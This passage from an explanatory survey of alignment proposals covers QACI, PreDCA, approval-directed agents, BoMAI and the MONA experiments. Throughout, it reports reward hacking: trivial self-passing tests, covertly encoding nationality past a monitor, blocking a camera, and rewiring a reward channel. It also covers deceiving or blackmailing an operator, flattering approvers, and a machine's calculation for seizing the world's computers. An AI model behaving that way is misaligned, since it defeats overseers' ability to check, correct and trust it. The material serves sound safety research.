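In another version, she reports only a number, which the machine tries to maximize. The number can still depend on what the machine does, because she could use her computer to simulate our world, including the machine, and grade the result.

The machine cannot change the standards inferred from the person's data, because researchers collected that data before switching the machine on. If the machine drugs the person tomorrow, the simplest program that matches the earlier data is the same, and so are its conclusions. The learning process is therefore uninfluenceable in the sense of Armstrong and colleagues.

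The machine could still influence the virtual person if she simulates it while making up her mind, because its behaviour would become part of what she thinks about. She might see that it will cooperate only if she reports an easy goal, and give in. Critics considered this a strong argument against the whole approach. Defenders reply that her deliberation should take no input from the machine and should not run a copy of it until she knows how to do so safely.

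Christiano himself does not think that the construction is an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

### The simplest match may not be a brain

Four months before he published the construction, Christiano (2011) discussed in *Hazards for formal specifications* what can go wrong when a definition identifies a person by the simplest specification of her behaviour. If the universe is deterministic and has short laws, that specification may describe the whole universe.

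Suppose that a direct description of her brain takes $10^{15}$ bits, while the laws of physics, the initial state and an address for her brain take 2,000 bits together. The second program is far shorter and reproduces every recorded output. But it calculates only what she really did, whatever new input it is given. She never entered the imaginary environment, so the program does not determine what she would report there.

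A designer could require a program that responds to its inputs, but would then have to define what counts as responding. Alternatively, the designer could accept the program for the whole universe and define how to change something inside it.

### Replacing a question in the past

Tamsin Leake takes this second approach with question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI). Leake and Persson developed the mathematics at the research group Orthogonal and set it out in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*.

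A person at a computer receives a long file, called the question, and has a fixed period, perhaps a day, to write another long file, called the answer. The content of the original question hardly matters, because it mainly serves to mark a place that the definition can find again inside a model of the world.

The definition weighs computable hypotheses about the world by their simplicity. Within each hypothetical world $w$, it looks for the places where the question $q$ and the answer $a$ are stored. It then replaces $q$ with a different question $q'$, lets the laws of that world run forward, and reads whatever file now appears in the answer's place. In simplified notation, with $\ell$ for a pair of locations $(\ell_q,\ell_a)$,

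$$\mathrm{QACI}(q')=\sum_w P(w)\sum_{\ell}P(\ell\mid w,q,a)\;\mathrm{read}_{\ell_a}\bigl(w[\ell_q\leftarrow q']\bigr)$$

The result is a probability distribution over answers, since both the world and the locations are uncertain.

One day is too short to settle what is good, but the person can write a note about her progress and ask for it to become the next question. The definition then reruns the day with that note in place of the original file. By repeating this, she can turn one recorded day into thousands of days of work, and her last answer is a utility function for the machine. The recorded day is over before the machine acts, so editing the stored files later achieves nothing.

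If the file is long, the definition is unlikely to pick out the wrong place by coincidence. Suppose the right location takes 1,000 bits to describe and the question is a random file of a million bits. There are about $2^{1001}$ rules of at most 1,000 bits for picking data out of the world, and the chance that an unrelated one yields this exact file is $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Copies of the file are a more serious problem. If a backup server also holds the question and has a shorter address, the definition may replace the backup instead, so the person still reads the original file and gives her original answer.

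Leake and Persson believe their formalisation fills in most of the critical details. Orthogonal's index of the project, *the QACI alignment plan*, lists separate work on the location problem and on how an AI with such a goal would run over time. QACI is still a specification that no one could run as a program, because its sum over possible worlds raises the same difficulties as AIXI's.

### Finding the user among the machine's causes

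Vanessa Kosoy's earlier design, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), inspired Leake. It is meant to calculate a person's utility function without asking the person anything.

Kosoy starts from hypotheses about the universe that also imply which programs are running in it. A person's mind counts as a program in this sense. Some of these programs are agents, and an agent $H$ is a precursor of the machine $M$ if $M$ would not be running had $H$ behaved differently:

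$$\exists\,\pi:\quad do(H=\pi)\;\Rightarrow\;M\text{ does not run}$$

The engineer who switched the machine on is a precursor, but her parents are too, so the classification step has to pick the user from among the precursors. The machine then assists the user by maximising her utility function. Because she existed before the machine, it has no reason to change her in order to change its goal.

Even the test for precursors raises a technical difficulty. Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesianism, represents uncertainty by sets of probability distributions, as Wyeth and Hutter's credal sets do. The theory evaluates what would have happened if the engineer had stayed at home by keeping only the distributions in which she stays at home. A hypothesis under which she certainly came to work contains no such distributions. Kosoy has suggested blurring such a hypothesis until it contains some.

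To infer what an agent $G$ wants, PreDCA gives each utility function $U$ a weight proportional to

$$\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\bigl[U(\ulcorner G\urcorner,\pi)\ge U(\ulcorner G\urcorner,G^*)\bigr]}$$

Here $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest description of $U$, $G^*$ is the policy that $G$ actually follows, and $U(\ulcorner G\urcorner,\pi)$ is the expected utility if $G$ followed $\pi$ instead. The denominator is the probability that a policy drawn at random from a distribution $\xi$ does at least as well as $G^*$. A utility function therefore gets a high weight if it is simple and few other policies would do as well by its measure.

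Taking logarithms turns the weight into a score in bits. Suppose an engineer's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and covers 5,000 yes-or-no choices, and a sensible account of her tastes takes 200 bits. If $\xi$ assigns equal probability to all sequences of choices, a random sequence satisfies her tastes as well as her own policy does with probability $2^{-1500}$. If $\xi$ assigns more probability to short policies, that probability is $2^{-600}$. These numbers are invented, but the comparison does not depend much on their exact values.

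| Candidate utility function | Length in bits | Score if all policies are equally likely | Score if short policies are likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her tastes | 200 | 1,300 | 400 |
| Her tastes with the sign reversed | 205 | −205 | −205 |
| Nothing matters | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Do exactly what she does | 1,005 | 3,995 | −5 |

The formula rules out the anti-rational reading that Mindermann and Armstrong could not exclude by simplicity, because it assumes that people serve their own goals better than random policies would, which is one of the normative assumptions the two called for. The last row shows an early objection from critics. If all policies are equally likely, the best explanation of the engineer's behaviour is that she values behaving exactly as she does. A $\xi$ that favours short policies avoids this, because her own policy then has a probability of about $2^{-1000}$, so the goal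 of copying it can score at most about 1,000 bits.

Systematic biases are harder to exclude. Suppose the engineer has a habit of taking the cup on the left. Adding "prefers the left-hand cup" to her utility function makes it 20 bits longer but raises her apparent skill from 600 bits to 650. The score rises from 400 to 430, so the formula counts the habit as a preference. It makes this mistake whenever a bias takes fewer bits to describe than it adds to her apparent skill, and regular biases take few bits to describe. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* makes a similar point about whole societies. Human biases may be so numerous and systematic that even a very capable framework couldn't separate a real consensus from a civilisation's quirks, and mistaking one for the other could have awful consequences.

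Leake preferred QACI for the related reason that it is hard to predict whether the mathematics would capture the part of the user's mind whose goals we want the machine to serve. Kosoy defends her approach by arguing that "agent" and "value" are natural concepts with a fairly simple core, so a formal definition has a chance of capturing them.

Kosoy has since developed PreDCA into physicalist superimitation. The hypotheses are "physicalist" because they describe the universe and the programs in it, instead of only the machine's percepts. "Superimitation" means that the machine does what the user would do if she had the same aims and were much better at achieving them. In outline, it identifies the user $H$, infers $U_H$ and follows

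$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\,\mathbb E[U_H\mid\pi]$$

This design is theoretical too, and it depends on parts of infra-Bayesianism that are still under development.

### Deciding what to value

June Ku's construction lies between Kosoy's and Christiano's. It analyses a brain directly, as PreDCA does, but it aims at what the person would value after improving her own judgement. Ku wrote it as program code, which starts from a causal model of the world and the brains in it:

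$$\text{brain}\;\to\;\text{decision algorithm}\;\to\;\text{rational utility function}\;\to\;\text{the AI's utility function}$$

The decision algorithm describes the brain in terms of beliefs and preferences. Some of these preferences are about what to value or how to decide, as when a person enjoys gossip but wishes she didn't. Ku defines a person's rational utility function as the one her decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions about what to value or how to decide, without unrelated changes to her values. The AI's goal includes the rational utility functions of all the brains in the model.

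Ku knows of only one incomputable part of the code, the part that measures complexity, and a finite approximation could replace it. Even then, the code would be far from practical, because it evaluates how a brain responds to every possible input, and there are $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, possible inputs of just 300 bits.

Critics have asked how the code could tell a relevant change of values from an unrelated distortion. In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, one participant prefers Christiano's proposal because it assumes less about the nature of ethics. The participant doubts that fundamental norms determine people's moral views, which seem to depend heavily on the competition for status around them. Some people may now want to protect their views from further reflection, and a procedure that respects their preferences about their own values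 might freeze those views. Christiano's virtual person could at least reconsider after leaving her usual company.

### Hypotheses with inhabitants

The exact definitions all measure simplicity by program length, and some short programs describe worlds whose inhabitants have their own goals. The malign-prior argument is based on this.

In a hypothetical world with short laws and vast computing resources, the inhabitants work out that people elsewhere are using a universal prior to define an AI's goal. They simulate our world, copy the brain data or the QACI files exactly, and write the copy to a conspicuous place in their own world. When the definition requires something that is not in the data, such as the virtual person's report, they supply an answer that suits them. The program "run that world and read the conspicuous place" matches everything we recorded, so it counts as a hypothesis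 about our person.

In an honest hypothesis, the laws of our world might take 400 bits and the address of the data 600, for a total of 1,000. The rival's laws might take the same 400 bits. Its address takes only 300, because the inhabitants chose a place that short programs can find. Singling out our decision from the many they could have targeted takes another 250. The rival's total is then 950 bits, which gives it $2^{50}$ times the weight of the honest hypothesis. If singling out our decision takes 350 bits instead, the honest hypothesis has $2^{50}$ times the weight of the rival. Nobody knows how to estimate these lengths, so the argument shows how the definition could fail without showing that it would.

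Christiano had discussed a closely related problem in 2011. An agent that simulates a person's world, and has far greater resources, can predict what experimenters will see and alter the experiment without their noticing. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the simulation reproduces all of it. The twin hypotheses that Cohen and colleagues used to argue against imitation also match the data and then depart from it, but here the simulating agents choose to depart when they have the most to gain.

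The argument only requires that the machine give enough weight to the hypothesis that we are living in somebody's simulation, or that the definition select that hypothesis. The hypothesis does not have to be true, so replying that every safety proposal must assume it is false does not answer the argument.

Penalising slow programs would count against a rival hypothesis that simulates our world inside another one, but also against the correct hypothesis, which finds one brain by simulating a universe. Kosoy would instead deal with the attackers in the classification step, where one could reject a supposed precursor far more capable than any human. She accepts that this threat makes parts of her design weird and complicated.

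Remote agents might also influence the machine by threats. A commenter on *An argument against indirect normativity* agrees that a distant attacker could use blackmail to take control of an AI not designed to resist it, and says that nobody yet knows how to describe an arrangement in which blackmail fails. But the commenter adds that this is true of any AI with a certain kind of decision theory, whether or not its goal is indirect. If so, blackmail is no reason to prefer a directly specified goal. The malign prior is an objection more specific to indirect goals, because with such a goal the prior determines the goal itself as well as the machine's predictions.

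### What could go wrong in the deliberation

Even if the definition identifies the right person, its designers must decide how she will live while she thinks. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that every such decision is a hidden decision about ethics. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, so perhaps the model should leave it out. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, seems important to the empathy behind our ethical beliefs. Some people think best on a walk, so the model may need to include a body that can walk and a place to do it. Designers also have to choose how long the simulation runs, and people have much weaker intuitions about that than about right and wrong.

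Defenders of indirect normativity reply that the details matter less if the deliberation continues until its conclusions stop changing. The post allows that a true utility function might stand out so clearly that almost everybody who thinks for long enough will find it. But people might also settle on different utility functions depending on where they start, and the post considers the first possibility too uncertain to bet the future of sentient life on. A second reply is that the virtual person does not need a finished theory of ethics. She could report something like "ask people and do what they want", and many slightly different versions of her would reach the same conclusion.

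She may also make mistakes. In QACI, suppose each day's work has a one in a thousand chance of introducing an error that later days don't catch. Over a thousand days, the chance of at least one such error is about 63 per cent. If three copies did each day's work and took a majority vote, and their errors were independent, the chance of failure would fall to about three in a million per day, or 0.3 per cent over the thousand days. But the copies are the same person on the same morning, so they will probably share her blind spots.

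The choice of person would be controversial. The post argues against a "philosopher-sovereign" whose conclusions bind everyone else, and recommends coherent extrapolated volition instead because it draws on more people. The definition could also include many brains, but its designers would then need a rule for combining the brains' reports.

The project could also harm the virtual person. Writing the definition harms nobody, and the machine may be able to reason about her conclusions without running her mind. But if it simulates her in detail, she may be conscious, and the definition may require centuries of isolation and a very large number of copies. Whoever supplied the brain data could consent for herself, but it is less clear that she could consent for the copies. The copies could report that the project should stop, but the machine would learn this only by predicting the report or running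 the simulation.

### Acting on a number that nobody can compute

No machine will calculate any of these expressions exactly, so a machine that pursues one has to assign probabilities to the values the expression might have, much as a mathematician can be fairly confident of a conjecture before anybody proves it. Arbital argues that designers could also let an AI work out what "$do(a)$" should mean in the utility formula.

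Supporters hope that early guesses will be good enough to prevent disasters. People can already predict some of what a thoughtful person would report after centuries of reflection; for example, she would presumably not ask for everyone to be killed. A machine as capable as its designers should be able to make the same prediction, and could improve it by asking them. Its remaining uncertainty can keep it cautious, as in an assistance game. If a plan is worth 10 when it is acceptable under the expression and −1,000 when it is not, the machine should go ahead only if it is at least about 99 per cent confident that the plan is acceptable.

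This caution depends on the machine understanding what the expression is for and including the large loss among its guesses. If the machine maximises a slightly wrong estimate of the expression, it is exposed to Goodhart's law, just as an agent with a faulty model of humans is.

The machine also has a reason to seek computing power, which would help it improve its estimate. Suppose it expects to achieve 5 with its present estimate and 9 if it first takes over the world's computers to improve it. If the takeover is wrong by the expression's standard, the machine loses 100. The takeover's expected value is $9-100r$, where $r$ is the probability that it is wrong by that standard, so the machine goes ahead whenever $r$ is below 0.04. The better estimate might show that the takeover was a terrible mistake, but the machine would have that estimate only afterwards.

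## Can people do the looking ahead instead of the agent?

Taking over the world's computers, tampering with a reward channel and seizing an electricity grid all begin with a step that gains the agent little by itself. The agent takes that step because its objective also includes what happens afterwards.

An agent whose objective covered only the present step would not have that motive, but it would also lose most of its usefulness. Hutter's chess player, for example, could hardly tell one move from another if it looked only at the next reward. In several designs, a person therefore supplies the foresight by judging where an action is likely to lead. The agent maximises that judgement and gives no weight to later steps.

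### Rating actions instead of outcomes

Paul Christiano proposed the basic version in 2014. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a person called Hugh oversees a machine called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Write $A_k(a)$ for Hugh's rating of action $a$ at step $k$. In shortened notation, AIXI and Arthur choose by

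$$\text{AIXI:}\quad a_k=\arg\max_a\,\mathbb E\bigl[r_k+r_{k+1}+\cdots+r_m\mid a\bigr]$$

$$\text{Arthur:}\quad a_k=\arg\max_a\,\mathbb E\bigl[A_k(a)\bigr]$$

The second line contains no later step, so next year matters to Arthur only if Hugh thinks about it when he rates today's action. Arthur also differs from the agent that follows people's present verdict, because that agent predicts the consequences itself.

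| Design | Who predicts the consequences | Who scores them |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | The agent | The reward signal |
| Present verdict | The agent | A model of people as they are now |
| Approval | The person, as the agent models him | The same person |

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 6 at every step for honest work. It can also spend one step rewiring its reward channel. That step earns nothing, but every later step earns 10. Over $m$ steps, honest work earns $6m$ and rewiring earns $10(m-1)$, so an agent that maximizes its total reward will rewire whenever it has at least three steps left. With a hundred steps left, rewiring earns it 390 more than honest work.

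Now suppose the machine maximises only Hugh's rating of the present step. He rates working at 6 and opening the panel at 1, because he can't see what good opening it would do. The machine therefore works, however many steps remain. Hugh only has to find the rewiring less useful than working; he doesn't have to recognise it as tampering. But if he mistakes it for maintenance and rates it at 7, the machine opens the panel.

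Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker judge of the two limits how good his decisions can be. Arbital gives several reasons why Hugh might still want Arthur. Most of the ratings are hypothetical, so Hugh can oversee many machines while he relaxes. He can also, hypothetically, spend hours on each of the billions of small decisions that Arthur makes every second, such as which line of a chess game to examine next. The whole system could then be much smarter than Hugh. Arthur could also help design a better overseer for his successor.

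Arthur's choice depends on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh still rates the best action 1, but gives −200 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.5 for an unnecessary detour, the expected rating is $0.99-2=-1.01$ for driving and about 0.5 for the detour, so Arthur takes the detour.

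Christiano expects mistakes in such a design to do limited harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur works half-heartedly, whereas a machine with a slightly wrong goal has an incentive to hide the error from him. Arthur is also easier to correct, because he gains nothing now from protecting his later ratings. He resists a change to his code only if Hugh would approve of his resisting. Hugh needs only a few hours at his desk to consider an action, which is much closer to ordinary life than the centuries of reflection in Christiano's earlier construction.

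Some problems remain after the change of objective. To predict Hugh's ratings well, Arthur may need internal parts that pursue goals of their own. Christiano suggests choosing Arthur's internal steps by approval too, but he considers this an open question, and probably the most important one. If Arthur learns about approval from examples, the simplest explanation of the examples may be a program that imitates Hugh in order to influence Arthur, as in the malign-prior argument.

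### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, keep AIXI's reward but end the agent's objective when a door opens. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is the formal version of Cohen's sealed room. A human operator sits inside with it, sets it a task and supplies the rewards. An episode has at most $m$ steps, and if the operator leaves early, no more reward arrives in that episode. At the start of episode $i$, BoMAI picks the most probable model of the world, $\hat\nu$, and plans to maximise

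$$\mathbb E_{\hat\nu}\bigl[r_{i,0}+r_{i,1}+\cdots+r_{i,m-1}\bigr]$$

This horizon is longer than Arthur's, so BoMAI can plan within the episode. But it can't affect anything outside until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it tries to maximize. The operator then decides how to use what BoMAI has told him, so the long-term future depends on his foresight.

The argument can fail if BoMAI has the wrong model of the world. One model might simulate the room until the operator enters a reward, while another might simulate the building for a further day and then read the same number from a backup disk. Both would fit every past reward. An agent that used the second model would think that altering the disk tomorrow could raise its reward today, so it would have a motive to influence events outside the room.

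Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if, roughly, it has no such route from the outside world back to the episode's reward. They call an agent unambitious if it plans with a benign model. To favour benign models, they give BoMAI a prior that penalises models for using memory. If each extra unit of memory divided a model's starting weight by 100, a model that needed three more units than its rival would start with a millionth of the rival's weight.

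With a severe enough penalty, BoMAI provably uses only benign models from some episode onwards, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. It also provably collects reward at a human level or better eventually. It does this by letting a human mentor take over some episodes, more often when it expects to learn more from doing so.

The safety theorem requires that some model in BoMAI's list describes its world perfectly, and that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than this true model. The second requirement is plausible because simulating the room and the building should take more memory than simulating the room alone. Cohen and colleagues also looked at programs on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning and found that, among those with above-average scores, memory use rose with the size of the environment. This is weak evidence for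 an assumption about ideal predictors, and they present it only as a sign that the assumption can be tested.

The theorem also covers only the long run. For the early episodes, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will learn that reward stops when the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Like AIXI, BoMAI needs far too much computation for anyone to run.

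An unambitious agent such as BoMAI may still deceive, because it gains by giving a convincing answer whether or not the answer is right. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can discover the error, go back in and ask for the best argument against the next proposal. They take blackmail more seriously, since BoMAI could threaten damage outside to get a high reward and would have no reason to call off the threat. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing when he leaves. This defence works if he knows what he has been persuaded to do, but they accept that he might act for BoMAI without knowing it.

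### Training on one step at a time

Christiano's agent and BoMAI are only theoretical designs. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method and tested it. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, aims to prevent reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Reward tampering is one kind of reward hacking. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions, none of which is enough by itself.

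In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later. MONA cuts this link by treating each step as an episode of its own. In state $s_i$, the agent learns to choose

$$a_i=\arg\max_a\,\bigl(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\bigr)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. Farquhar and colleagues use the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues to show that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state its action produces and the two rewards for that action.

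They compared the methods in three environments, giving both the same feedback.

In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, and this score counted a tenth as much as the code's score. Suppose careful tests score 1 and the code then passes 70 per cent of them, for a total of $0.1+0.7=0.8$. Trivial tests that any code can pass might score 0.8, for a total of $0.08+1=1.08$. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore gives the trivial tests more reward. MONA trains the test-writing step on the test score alone, so the careful tests get more reward, 0.1 compared with 0.08.

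After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent did what this predicts. When asked to sort a list, it wrote a program that returned the list unchanged and repeated the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. The MONA agent used Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more reward in training but did worse on good tests that Farquhar and colleagues had held back.

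Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked co-author David Lindner why MONA worked here, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner answered that the scoring model probably also had some preference for thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. So MONA's success in this environment probably depended partly on the scoring model's preference for thorough tests over, say, ten identical ones, which a human judge might share.

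The second environment used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning nationality, and a monitor penalised any hint of it. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. By construction, nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

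MONA scored roughly 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, with almost no penalties from the monitor, by describing the same finances more harshly when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and MONA's did not.

The monitor does not seem to have taught the agent to hide nationality. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still encoded nationality covertly. The team suspects that the original model already avoided mentioning it.

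The third environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. Pushing in one box in five steps would earn 0.95. Blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both might take twenty steps and earn 1.80. The ordinary agent blocked the camera, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in one box.

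In that test, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, so the overseer knew what to do. Farquhar and colleagues then added random errors to the approval. The agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with large errors it performed well without tampering at some horizon. They also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned the blocking. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, since merely steering the agent away from the hack would not have removed a hack it already knew.

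A further environment, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, produced no clear result. The team expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating but settled on bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA.

All these environments were built to provoke reward hacking, and two of them last only two steps. Lindner told AXRP in June 2025 that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but didn't achieve them, partly because the agents available when they began were too weak to train on complex tasks. He expected such tests to be much easier by the time of the interview.

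### When the approver looks at the outcome

If the overseer sees what actually happens before giving approval, the approval can pass later rewards back to earlier steps. Farquhar and colleagues tried this way of improving the approval with the loans. They gave each summary to a separate, unchanging copy of the model, let it decide, and used its score as the approval. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, even though each step was still trained by itself.

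They set out a range of ways to form the approval, from the safest to one that gives up all of MONA's protection.

| How the overseer judges an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Would it help me finish the task myself? | Rejects plans the overseer could not carry out |
| How useful is it likely to be if the agent continues? | Misses good plans the overseer cannot follow |
| What does a prediction market or research team expect? | They may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
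| What happens when the overseer finishes the task in a simulator? | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| What happens when the agent finishes it in a simulator? | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| What happens in the real world? | Identical to ordinary training |

They used the second kind in their main experiments and expect that it will often be the right choice.

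### Must people now do the agent's thinking?

Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) started much of the debate about these methods. One objection is that people giving approval have to work out consequences that the agent could work out better. Suppose an agent sends an email and nobody can yet tell whether it was a good idea. An ordinary trainer can give the email a reward of 0, wait for the reply and reward that, and the algorithm passes the credit back to the email. An approver has to judge the email when it is sent. If the approver waits for the reply instead, every email in a manipulative series can earn approval. The loan experiment with the unchanging copy supports this.

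Defenders reply that somebody has to predict long-term effects, since nobody can wait a hundred years to reward one action. If we do not trust the agent to select what we would consider good, people have to make the prediction, perhaps with help from other machines. Critics answer that people would then predict an outcome and score it in their heads, so their approval would still be a reward, but one that takes more work to produce.

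The defenders mainly argue that small errors in approval do less harm than small errors in reward. They mention a boat-racing game in which a trained boat went round in circles collecting points. A person rating its moves would not have approved of the circling.

Suppose the feedback overrates one situation by 1 point per step. An agent that maximises its total score over a thousand remaining steps can collect up to 1,000 undeserved points there, so it will give up nearly that many points elsewhere to reach the situation and stay in it. An agent that maximises approval of single actions will take an overrated action when it comes up, but has no reason to arrange for it to come up again.

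This works for isolated errors, but an approver can also make the same kind of error everywhere. If he approves of whatever he expects to produce more berries, he may approve of buying land, borrowing money and gaining influence, and the agent will acquire power just as a berry maximiser would. Defenders expect him to object once he sees the agent trying to take over the world. That seems reasonable if he can recognise the attempt from a single step.

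AXRP discusses Ngo's example of an AI system that writes the first paragraph of a book. The supervisor imagines the finished book selling well, doesn't realise that it will be propaganda for AI, and approves the paragraph. Filan concludes that an approver is safe if he doesn't foresee the high score, or if he foresees it and also sees what is wrong with how it comes about. The danger is an approver who foresees the success but not the method, for instance when the agent hands a task to a company or a program that will certainly meet its specification, but in some way the approver cannot follow.

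Lindner agrees that this is the key problem in designing the approval and that his team has no general solution. He expects such approvers to be rare, and argues that training is unlikely to find these plans because each step has to look good by itself. The second argument depends on gradual training, because an ideal agent that compared every possible action by its predicted rating would not need to find the right first step by chance.

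Ngo also warns that a system trained on short horizons may still think far ahead. Defenders concede this, and Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes an incentive. A language model may already have long-term aims from earlier training, and MONA's rule would not remove an aim that leads to well-rated steps.

### Persuading the approver in one step

Under MONA, the agent still has a reason to influence how the person rates its current action. It can succeed in a single step by flattering the person or giving a misleading explanation. In the programming environment, the agent sometimes wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues discouraged this with a penalty for long programs.

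They argue that such tricks are easier to catch within one step. If an agent has a hundred options at each step, an overseer of one step must consider a hundred actions, while an overseer of ten steps must consider $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, sequences. Early actions can also lead to situations people don't understand, and people are more likely to trust the score when they don't understand the situation. But a step can be as large as a whole research report, and a single sentence might win over a tired approver.

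Designers therefore have to choose how much the agent may do before somebody judges it. Lindner suggests to AXRP that for a research agent, this might mean rating its approach after an hour instead of its result after a day. His rule is to choose the longest step in which the system could not cause a catastrophe or set up something irreversible. Farquhar and colleagues admit that nobody knows how short that step would have to be for a system far more capable than people.

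Helping the approver judge better can bring outcomes back into the approval. Farquhar and colleagues cite Liang and colleagues, who reduce flattery by showing raters a simulation of what happens after they take a model's advice. This helps against one-step tricks, but it also lets later outcomes shape the rating, which is how the multi-step hack returned in the loan experiment. Farquhar and colleagues would leave outcomes out and counter flattery in other ways, such as with AI systems that help people find faults in an answer.

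### What short horizons cost

In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game baffled experts, who later came to see it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made that move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer could have seen how good it was.

Filan is less sure. He said on AXRP that Lee took the move seriously as soon as he saw it, and that people can see the point of many surprising moves by Go programs after looking about ten moves ahead, in a game of about 200. He would like someone to train a Go program with approval from a strong amateur and measure how far it surpasses the amateur.

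Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the overseer would alone, provided that the approval for an action equals the reward the overseer would go on to collect after it. For example, if the overseer would win a game 60 per cent of the time after his usual move and 70 per cent after another, the agent makes the other move. Lindner says that he often recognises an excellent research proposal that he would not have thought of himself, and he expects agents trained this way to become significantly better than people. He does not claim that they would match what ordinary training could achieve with a correct reward.

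How much a short horizon hurts performance therefore depends on the reward. In Go, the reward for winning is exactly right, so a short horizon can only make the agent miss good moves. The reward in the programming test was flawed, and the agent with the short horizon wrote better code.

Developers may not see this advantage, because the flawed reward is the easiest thing to measure and MONA scores lower on it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think people can still detect and fix most reward hacking. This adds to the competitive pressure that Cohen warns of. A developer who adopts a short horizon gets lower scores immediately, while a competitor who doesn't may look better on every benchmark until a hack goes undetected.
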